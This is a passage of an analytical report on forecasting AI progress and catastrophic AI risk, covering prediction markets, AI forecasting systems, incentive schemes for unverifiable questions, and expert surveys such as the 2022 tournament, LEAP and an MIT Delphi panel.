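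A few traders, rather than a large crowd, may make a price accurate. *Price formation in field prediction markets* (Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) adapted a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle to find the traders whose trades moved prices in an informative way, and they were the small minority described earlier. Gómez-Cram and co-authors studied 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and about $13.8 billion of trading between 2023 and 2025. According to The Jerusalem Post, they similarly found that about 3% of traders accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer.

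If 3% of traders are informed, a pool of 1.72 million accounts includes more than 50,000 informed traders. The Manifold markets in Rasooly and Rozzi's field experiment had 27 traders on average, so at that rate a typical market would have fewer than one informed trader. The share may be higher on specialist questions, but a market that small can easily have no informed traders, which would explain why a single uninformed bet could distort prices in these markets for two months.

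### Contracts on AI

People can forecast AI by stating probabilities on Metaculus, betting play money on Manifold, or betting dollars on Polymarket and Kalshi. The easiest questions to run on these sites have a date and a result that anyone can check. For example, the Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest open to people and machines. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that an AI system would win that summer's cup and a 95% chance that one would win before 2030, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In September, AI systems took the top two places, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Events with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven, so this result doesn't prove the forecast wrong. Someone would have to score many such questions to find out whether forecasters regularly underestimate AI.

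Catastrophes are much harder to trade on. A contract on human extinction can never pay its buyers, so its price would be close to zero whatever traders believed. A contract on a smaller disaster could pay out, but the exchange would have to specify in advance how many deaths count and how to establish that AI caused them. Real-money exchanges also earn their income from trading, and traders prefer questions that free up their money soon. A market on mass deaths also invites the kind of protest that ended the Policy Analysis Market in 2003.

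Metaculus avoids the first of these problems, since its forecasters do not buy anything, but its questions still need a clear definition and an eventual answer. An exchange can more easily list possible early signs of a catastrophe, such as whether a public model will pass a certain hacking test this year. The price then gives information about the sign, but no trader has a stake in correctly judging how strongly the sign indicates a catastrophe.

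### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems could supply some of the participants that thin markets and small panels lack, and they have improved quickly. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported results from ForecastBench, a continuing test on hundreds of questions. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081 on the scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The trend suggested that models would match superforecasters in November 2026.

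By July 2026 ForecastBench's organisers had reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single round in July 2024, when the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated. The objection to ForecastBench is fair, but the gap has also closed on Metaculus, which compares AI systems with professionals who answer the same questions at the same time. On questions from May to August 2026, ten professional forecasters led the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's own scale, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the lead had been 20 points, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

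AI forecasts are also cheap. The Astral Codex Ten article describes a test in which a system made by the company FutureSearch estimated a 7% chance that the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. A rival system, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave between 5% and 10%. Nobody will know the outcome until 2040, but a three-month Delphi study would cost thousands of times as much.

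Whether such systems would improve a thin market depends on where their answers come from. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied a market's forecast when given one. Its answers correlated at 0.994 with the market's, and it repeated the exact figure on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system did as well as the market on US interest rates, largely by relying on trackers of market prices. Copying the price works when the price is accurate. But if one of a market's 27 traders has just pushed the price five points the wrong way, a system that copies it would make the mistake look better supported.

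Adding more AI systems does not necessarily add more evidence. Ten systems built on two or three underlying models and reading the same articles share much of their evidence, like ten people who have watched the same coin flips. Extremizing their average forecast (moving it closer to 0% or 100%), as Dana and colleagues did for volunteers with varied knowledge, would make it overconfident.

AI systems also have a much shorter record on unprecedented questions. The Astral Codex Ten author asked the two systems for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen 2.2%. The author did not accept these figures, arguing that the question was probably unlike those on which the systems had proved accurate. The author adds that AI specialists, including safety advocates, have previously predicted the course of AI better than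 superforecasters. That could be a good reason to discount the two answers, but the author supports such a treaty and may be biased.

The public systems have not seen the test results of unreleased models, which are often the evidence that an organiser most wants. A company could give an AI forecaster all its internal reports, including those that teams keep from one another. The forecaster could then read each team's evidence directly and would not have to infer it from trades, the step at which Galanis's agents failed. Outsiders would have to trust the company's choice of which reports to give it.

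## Questions that resolve late or never

Laboratory markets pay out within minutes, but someone who bets in 2026 on whether AI will cause a particular disaster by 2050 may have to wait 24 years. The wait alone can keep a wrong price from being corrected.

### Money tied up until 2050

Suppose a contract on such a disaster trades at 0.10 and a trader puts the chance at 0.03. Betting against the disaster costs $0.90 and pays $1 with probability 0.97, so the trader expects to gain 7.8% over 24 years, or about 0.3% a year. A bond that pays 4% a year would turn the same $0.90 into $2.31. The contract's price would have to reach 0.62 before the trader expected to do as well by betting as by buying the bond.

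Buyers have less money at stake than sellers. A trader who puts the chance of the event at 0.30 can buy the contract for $0.10 and expects to triple the money by the time it resolves, a return of 4.7% a year. Worried traders therefore have some reason to buy, while unworried traders have almost none to sell, so the price of an unlikely event can stay too high.

A trader can sell the contract before 2050. But someone who plans to sell in 2028 makes money only if other traders have changed their minds by then, and so has to forecast their opinions as well as what happens with AI.

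*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, by the economist Caleb Maresca, reviews earlier work on this problem. Werner Antweiler showed in 2012 that tying up traders' money should push prices in long-dated markets towards 0.50. In 2013, Page and Clemen found that pattern in more than 500,000 trades on the exchange Intrade. In markets with over 100 days to run, prices around 0.20 and 0.80 were off by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points.

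Exchanges have responded by paying interest on open bets. Kalshi started in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, too recently for anyone to have compared many long-dated markets with and without interest. Maresca therefore simulated them with AI traders. Each market had ten copies of GPT-5.2 with $10,000 each. Half were told to tolerate high risk and half medium risk. Each trader privately saw 200 random draws from a process whose true probability was either 5% or 95%. They traded for ten rounds in a double auction and could put their remaining money into a safe asset that paid 4% a year or a risky one that paid 10% on average. The event resolved after either four days or two years, with or without 4% interest on bets, and Maresca ran 100 markets of each kind.

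| Measure at the end of trading | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the price, in percentage points | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Share of traders' wealth in the market | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Gap between best bid and best offer, in percentage points | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

The loss in accuracy was only 0.7 points, compared with the roughly 6 that Antweiler's theory predicts, and interest removed about 83% of it. Maresca suggests that part of the bias on Intrade arose because distant events are harder to forecast. Interest had a larger effect on how much money traders committed, which may make long-dated markets harder to manipulate.

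The simulation probably understates the problem for human traders. The two years existed only in the prompt, so no trader had to do without the money. Maresca also left out cautious traders after pilot runs because they hardly ever entered the market, and a long wait would deter cautious people most. With 200 draws each, every trader knew the answer fairly well. Even an error of 0.7 percentage points would be serious for a rare catastrophe, since it would nearly double an estimate of 1%.

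Interest also does little to reward research. In the 2050 example, it would raise the trader's expected return to about 4.3% a year, 0.3 points more than the bond pays, in exchange for a 3% chance of losing the stake.

### Payoffs nobody can collect

Waiting for a question to resolve is a smaller problem than a payment that the event itself makes worthless. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes a manager who asks staff for the chance that their firm will go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. If the firm fails, nobody gets paid, so the staff do best by reporting a chance of zero.

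A proper scoring rule doesn't encourage honest forecasts of human extinction if forecasters are charged only after the outcome is known. Suppose an organiser charges them by the quadratic rule in 2100. A forecaster who reports a probability of r pays r² if humanity survives and nothing if it doesn't, because nobody is left to pay. Reporting zero therefore minimises the expected payment whether the forecaster believes the probability is 1% or 40%.

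A market does no better, because a contract on extinction can never pay its buyers. If money can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a contract that pays $1 if humanity survives until 2100 is worth at most about 5.5 cents today. Someone has to put up a full dollar to back each pair of contracts, so nobody would trade. If the exchange paid interest, traders would buy the survival contract at almost any price, and the price of the extinction contract would settle near zero.

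Smaller disasters distort the price only partly. A trader who puts the chance of a disaster at 0.10, but sees only an even chance that the exchange could still pay afterward, should offer no more than about $0.05 for a contract that pays $1 if the disaster happens. People who want insurance against the disaster would push the price up, and an outside observer can't tell which effect is larger.

Scoring rules still work when checks are rare. Lehmann points out that researchers could pay people for honest forecasts on ten studies even if someone will repeat only one of them. This works only if the chance of a check doesn't depend on the answer. Forecasts about extinction fail this condition because people can check them only if extinction doesn't happen.

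### Bayesian truth serum

An organiser who can't compare answers with the outcome can compare them with one another. The simplest way is to pay people whose answers match. But someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph and is paid for matching a stranger's label should write "lynx", because the stranger probably doesn't know the species. An expert with unusual evidence about AI would have the same reason to leave it out of their answer.

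Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a way around this in 2004, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Respondents answer a multiple-choice question and also predict what share of people will give each answer. For their own answer they receive

ln(share who gave that answer ÷ average share that people predicted for it),

where the average is a geometric one. They also earn more the closer their predictions come to the actual shares, under a logarithmic rule. The scheme therefore favours answers that turn out to be more common than people expected.

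Suppose an AI company's security is equally likely to be weak or sound. If it is weak, 60% of the experts who work with the company have noticed a warning sign, and if it is sound, 20% have. The organiser asks each expert, "Have you noticed one?" Experts who have noticed a sign conclude that the security is probably weak and expect half of the others to say yes. Experts who have noticed nothing expect a third to say yes. If everyone else is honest, an expert who has noticed a sign expects to earn 0.11 by answering yes and to lose 0.19 by answering no. An expert who has noticed nothing expects to earn 0.05 by answering no and to lose 0.28 by answering yes. Both do better by answering honestly, and the payment for predictions doesn't change that.

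Experts do best by answering honestly because they treat their own experience as evidence about everyone else's. This works only if the group is large, its members start from the same odds, and each expects the others to be honest. Even then, the organiser learns only what the experts think, which may be wrong.

According to Lehmann, hardly any experiment has tested the scheme, because it is difficult to explain. Experimenters usually just tell people that honest answers will earn them the most, which Lehmann calls the intimidation method. It often works. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people asked hypothetically how much of their earnings they would donate said 77%, while people who had to give the money gave 44%. People who were asked hypothetically but told that honesty paid best said 47%. This is evidence that people believe the claim, but it might not persuade AI specialists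 who checked the mathematics.

In one experiment, Weaver and Prelec left out the claim and showed people only their scores. Over time, fewer of them said they recognised made-up names. That is better evidence for the scheme, though it comes from a question about memory. A 2019 application to long-term energy prices went badly. Experts who forecast that Australian oil prices would rise by 11% to 25% scored well, and so did those who forecast 51% or more, but those who forecast something in between had negative scores. If the scheme's assumptions had held, the scores couldn't have had two peaks.

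### Predicting another panel

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a rule that is easier to explain. The organiser divides forecasters with good records into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster's prize shrinks as the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median forecast grows. Forecasters who expect the other team to research the question carefully should do the same, since that team's median is then likely to be near the truth.

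Karger and colleagues tested the idea on ten questions whose answers they could check within weeks, such as the price of oil and the number of COVID-19 cases in New York. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. In the first, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes won $100 each. In the second, the prizes went to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of 17 superforecasters. In the third, they went to five people at random.

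The first two groups were almost equally accurate, with median scores of −0.53 and −0.52 (lower is better), and the difference was not significant (p = 0.40). The third group was clearly worse, at −0.34. On a second measure, which also accounted for how people spread their probabilities, forecasters paid on outcomes did slightly better than those paid for matching the superforecasters.

This is the best evidence for any of the substitutes, but the experiment didn't use two teams that predicted each other. The superforecasters were competing for a prize based on actual outcomes, and participants probably assumed that the superforecasters would be close to the truth. In a study of AI risk in 2100, neither team would be rewarded based on actual outcomes.

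### Markets that settle on their own last price

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, applied a similar idea to Hanson's market scoring rule. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier prices and report a probability. After each report, a random draw decides whether the market closes. The final report then takes the place of the outcome, and an earlier trader receives

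b × [final probability × ln(new ÷ old probability of the event) + (1 − final probability) × ln(new ÷ old probability of no event)].

With b = 100, a trader who raises the price from 0.5 to 0.8 earns 33.1 if the market closes at 0.9 and loses 22.3 if it closes at 0.5. If it closes at 1, the trader earns 47.0, the same as in an ordinary market when the event happens.

The last trader's forecast is a reasonable stand-in for the truth because that trader has seen everyone else's. Someone who trades just before the end could profit by misleading the last trader, so the last few traders, whom nobody can identify in advance, receive a flat fee instead. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium. They assume that traders are perfectly rational, start from the same odds and have information that is independent given the outcome. Experts who have read the same reports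 don't meet that last condition.

Experiments have tested only simpler versions, in which the contract pays the closing price. In a trial by Ahlstrom-Vij, described by Lehmann, people watched draws from an urn and traded play money on its share of black balls. Markets that paid the closing price were as accurate as ordinary ones, but so many participants failed the comprehension check that they may not have noticed the difference in payouts. In a trial with 78 people, Slamka and co-authors found that such markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one, though none of the markets beat guessing on yes-or-no questions.

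### Agreeing on an error

All these schemes in some way pay people for agreeing, and people can agree on something false. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once two of them have settled on any of these numbers, the third gains nothing by giving a different one.

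Karger and colleagues reply that one diligent forecaster can be enough. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, they have to do it too. This also requires everyone who does the work to arrive at the same number, but people who have studied AI risk for years still disagree widely.

Srinivasan and colleagues' rule gives traders less reason to be lazy, since they earn nothing if they all repeat the opening price. But it doesn't stop traders from agreeing on a false price. If everyone expects the market to close at 0.9, the first trader to move it there from 0.5 earns 36.8, whatever the true answer is.

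Gao and co-authors tested peer prediction in 2014. This relative of the Bayesian truth serum pays people according to how their reports compare with someone else's. Players soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, and people on a flat fee were more truthful. Conditions were unfavorable to the method, because players had many rounds to learn to coordinate and honesty took no effort. When research does take effort, payment based on other people's answers can help. In an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, participants could do extra work to learn which of two boxes was the right one. Those who bet on one another's answers did more of this work than those on a flat fee, though less than those who bet on the truth.

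Private evidence is the harder problem for AI risk. A forecaster who puts a risk at 20% because of an unpublished test, but expects the other team's median to be 5%, should report 5% to score well. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the evidence, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. If each has a 1% chance, which may be too high for a result inside an AI company, that figure rises to 61%.

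A second study by Karger and colleagues shows how agreement can mislead. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how 13 policies, such as a mask mandate, would change the number. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Their combined forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, but the official count was almost 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September.

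The rankings may still be right, since people can misjudge the size of an epidemic and still correctly judge which policy would reduce it most. Later research supported the teams' view that contact tracing and bans on large gatherings did relatively little, but gave less support to their top-ranked single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order. The two teams never spoke to each other, but they could consult the same published models, so their agreement doesn't count as two independent findings.

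A plain survey would have had the same weakness, and Lehmann argues that these methods only have to beat unpaid opinions. There is some evidence that they meet that standard. A 2025 study by Atanasov and co-authors found that, for unlikely events, paying people to come close to a combined forecast improved accuracy about as much as paying them by the quadratic rule. But the researchers could only measure this on questions with known answers.

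### Short-term questions as stand-ins

Another way to tie rewards to real outcomes is to pay for a related forecast that can be checked soon. In choice-matching, which Cvitanić and co-authors proposed in 2019, respondents answer one question that nobody can check and one that will resolve. Lehmann's example pairs the share of the world's energy that will come from fusion in 2100 with whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. Part of each person's reward depends on their own forecast of the milestone, and part on the average accuracy of everyone who gave the same answer about 2100. Sceptics about fusion expect other sceptics to forecast the milestone best, so they expect to earn the most by answering honestly about 2100.

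The method fails if people don't see the two questions as linked. In a Warsaw study, researchers paired how much residents would pay for solar panels with how much they would give to plant trees. Only 54% of respondents expected the two to rise together, and 25% expected the opposite. A similar pair for AI might be whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 and whether a public model will pass a certain hacking test next year. Someone who expects rapid progress and good safeguards would answer no to the first and yes to the second, and would not know which group to join.

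An organiser can also use the forecast on a short-term question to calculate the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose forecasters put the chance of a model passing the hacking test at 30%. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance after a pass and a 1% chance otherwise, its total chance is 3.7%. If the chance after a pass is 2% instead, the total is 1.3%. The estimate falls by almost two thirds because of a figure that no trader has a stake in getting right.

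*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) identifies "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes" as a problem. It proposes scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments, including judgments about which short-term questions are most informative. This could identify people who understand the range of expert opinion, but it would not detect a shared mistake about the best indicators. It would also leave open whether people who forecast well over a year or two are right about 2100.

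### The panel that forecast its own verdict

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to track what experts expect from AI. One question in the first report described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. No official body will announce which description was correct, so to make the answers scorable, the researchers asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match at that time.

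The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute reported this as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the share of the panel an expert expects to choose rapid progress can differ from the chance they give it. An expert who sees a 25% chance should expect 23% of the panel to choose it if they think 80% would recognise it if it happened and 4% would choose it even if it didn't. An expert who sees only a 10% chance should also expect 23% if they put those shares at 77% and 17%.

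Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, first objected to the survey's descriptions because even the slow one included AI that could do about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that the question asked only for the best match and promised to add this qualification. Murphy also defended calling the answers probabilities, partly by citing Karger and colleagues.

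Bouchard then pointed out that respondents had predicted what share of a panel would vote for each description. By 2 December, after another critic had raised the same point, the institute had corrected the report and its public summary, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid description.

Bouchard's volcano example helps explain the confusion. Suppose someone asks today what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted in the meantime. Almost all of them will agree, so the figure will be close to 0% or 100%. A person who puts the chance of an eruption at 51% should answer 51% if the penalty is the squared error, and 100% if it is the absolute error. The squared-error answer equals the person's probability only because the volcanologists will agree and be right.

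The LEAP panel may well disagree in 2030. Murphy mentioned that some respondents thought the slow description had already come true in 2025. If the people who wrote the report could mistake a predicted vote for a probability, some of the respondents probably did too, and nobody can now separate their answers from the rest. The institute could also have asked each expert for a direct probability, without scoring it. Readers could then have compared the experts' own beliefs with their predictions of the panel's vote.

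## AI risk estimates from surveys, tournaments and Delphi panels

LEAP is one of several groups that have estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe. Their estimates for the years up to about 2030 range from 0.01% to more than 20%. No pooled-information benchmark exists for these estimates, but readers can look at who answered, what they could learn from one another, and how they did on easier questions that have since resolved.

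### The 2022 tournament

In the summer of 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were superforecasters, and most of the others were specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics. They answered 172 questions, first alone and then in teams. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

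The organisers published the long-run forecasts in 2023 as *Forecasting Existential Risks*. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, the figures were 12% and 2.1%. Both groups changed their forecasts little after months of debate.

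The gap between the groups remained after they exchanged arguments, so it probably comes from how people interpret evidence they already share. If each group had held evidence the other lacked, the exchange should have brought them closer together, as it does in the coin example when everyone writes down their flips. A smaller follow-up by Rosenberg and co-authors, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, also supports this interpretation. People worried about AI discussed the risk at length with sceptics, and afterwards the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, while the median worried participant put it at 20%.

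By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of four questions about AI. Three were about scores on the language-model tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

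| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This is weak evidence that the specialists' 3% for extinction deserves more trust than the superforecasters' 0.38%, because there were only four questions and the same rapid progress in language models determined the outcome of all four. Specialists also expected faster change than the superforecasters in climate technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median specialist had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI.

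Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. The institute also found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero, so track records can't yet settle the dispute about extinction. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

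Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a forecaster from the middle of the field to roughly the 84th percentile, but the median was no more accurate than simply extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. Trend lines do well on such questions, but they would be of little use for predicting an unprecedented disaster.

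The median is also less helpful on extinction. Averaging works when people's errors cancel out, but the forecasters fell into two groups whose medians differed by a factor of eight. A combined median would therefore depend largely on how many people the organisers had invited from each group.

### A panel that answers every month

LEAP is a repeated survey that asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, in monthly waves, to state probabilities and give their reasons. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Pooling the experts' private information would remove the disagreement if that information were its only source, but the 2022 tournament suggests that much of the disagreement would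 remain.

The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a global catastrophe as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start. Panellists estimated the chance that AI would cause one under each of two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's answers. The last row, from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), gives the answers without any scenario.

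| World | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five in the two later columns and by more than twelve in the first. The rows are fairly consistent, since giving the rapid scenario a weight of about a quarter and the slow scenario the rest reproduces the unconditional answers for 2030 and 2050. This is only a rough check, because medians don't have to average in this way and LEAP also has a moderate scenario.

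In the rapid world, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. The written reasons help explain the spread of answers. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would push governments to take protective measures before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity.

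The tenth wave, in June and July, covered benefits and did not repeat the catastrophe questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects US life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years in the rapid world and 85 in the slow one. The panel expects longer lives in the rapid world even though it sees a one-in-ten chance of AI killing over a tenth of humanity there.

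LEAP has little track record yet, but early signs suggest that its experts also underestimate how fast AI improves. In spring 2026, their median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

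In 2025, Karger's team found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These famous mathematical problems each carry a million-dollar prize. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that a mathematician at Anthropic proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's AI in November 2026. The median forecast favored this outcome, but a 60% chance spread evenly over fifteen years gives only a 4% chance in the first year.

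LEAP's panel has come to expect a larger impact from AI. In its first wave and again nine months later, LEAP asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between the groups. Nine months of news seem to have narrowed the gap more than the arguments in the 2022 tournament did, although this question was about impact and not danger.

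A forecast can depend heavily on the exact terms of the question. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

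### The MIT Delphi study

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues organised a three-round Delphi panel at MIT on 24 kinds of AI risk. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain.

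For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm that AI might cause by late 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts did this twice, once assuming no new measures against AI risks and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. The table shows the average probability of the catastrophic level for four risks.

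| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Dangerous capabilities are abilities of the AI system itself, such as deceiving people or helping to design weapons, that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. The second row covers people who deliberately use AI as a weapon. The two categories overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong in either. Without new measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Even with new measures, none fell below 5%.

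The overall risk cannot be calculated from these figures alone. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85% likely. If a single disaster accounted for all of them, the overall chance could be as low as 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

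Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of everyone's answers, the anonymous written comments, and summaries of those comments. RAND's original method provided less feedback and asked only people with unusual answers for their reasons. After reading the others' comments, one expert raised their rating of the vulnerability of schools and universities from minimal to high, reasoning that students, teachers and administrators now all use AI tools.

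Saeri and colleagues do not report how far the answers moved between rounds, so readers can't tell how much the second and third rounds contributed, though someone could work it out from the published data. Little movement wouldn't necessarily mean that the experts had reconsidered and kept their answers, because the questionnaire automatically filled in each expert's previous ones. In Graefe and Armstrong's laboratory study, most of Delphi's advantage came from averaging, not from the second round.

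The comments also show that the experts were not all estimating the same thing. One asked whether to count all harm in which AI plays a part, or only the extra harm compared with a world without AI. Another gave low probabilities for harm from AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain, reasoning that it belonged under other headings, while a different expert counted deaths from plane crashes and misdiagnoses. Comments like these help an organiser rewrite a question, but by the third round it is too late to do so.

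The researchers acknowledge that the AI risk specialists they chose may be less well calibrated than forecasters with a track record. They also note that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may worry more than other experts, and that each person rated the areas in which they might be most worried. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not calibrated frequencies. A headline on the study's summary page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, less carefully presents the 10% figures as a property of the risks.

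The panel's makeup was another limit. Of the 227 participants who gave their type of employer, nine worked for a frontier AI company and twelve for a government, so even a perfectly run Delphi would have drawn on little private information about unreleased models. It could pool many specialists' interpretations of public evidence on many risks at once, which no one has tried with a market.

In one question, the whole panel, regardless of expertise, was asked which three risks worried them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, but only 26.8% of the experts chose that risk. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this list and twentieth by severity, so the ranking depends on whether an organiser asks the specialists on each risk or the whole panel.

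### How the threshold and the panel change the number

The MIT study puts the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 21.5%, while LEAP's experts put the chance of any kind of AI catastrophe by then at 0.3%. Much of the difference comes from how each study defines a catastrophe. LEAP's threshold is a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, which is 800 times the MIT study's threshold of a million deaths.

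| Panel | Harm | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT experts, mean | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% |
| LEAP experts, median | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| LEAP experts, median | Over 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.3% |
| 2022 tournament, AI specialists, median | Over 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.35% |
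| 2022 tournament, superforecasters, median | Over 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.01% |

The effect of the threshold is clearest in LEAP, where one panel answered both versions in the same wave. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event does happen, the experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031. For a similar date, the same panel gave a 0.3% chance of an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, which is about fifty times lower.

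The threshold can't be the whole explanation. LEAP's 16% is for an event that needs only 50 deaths and could come from any kind of AI risk, yet it is lower than the MIT panel's figure for one risk out of 24. The MIT rubric also counted harms that LEAP's question left out, such as a worldwide loss of privacy. The MIT study also reports the mean of the experts' answers, while LEAP reports the median, and a few very high estimates can raise a mean a lot without moving the median. If nine experts say 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 80%, the median is 5% and the mean is 19%.

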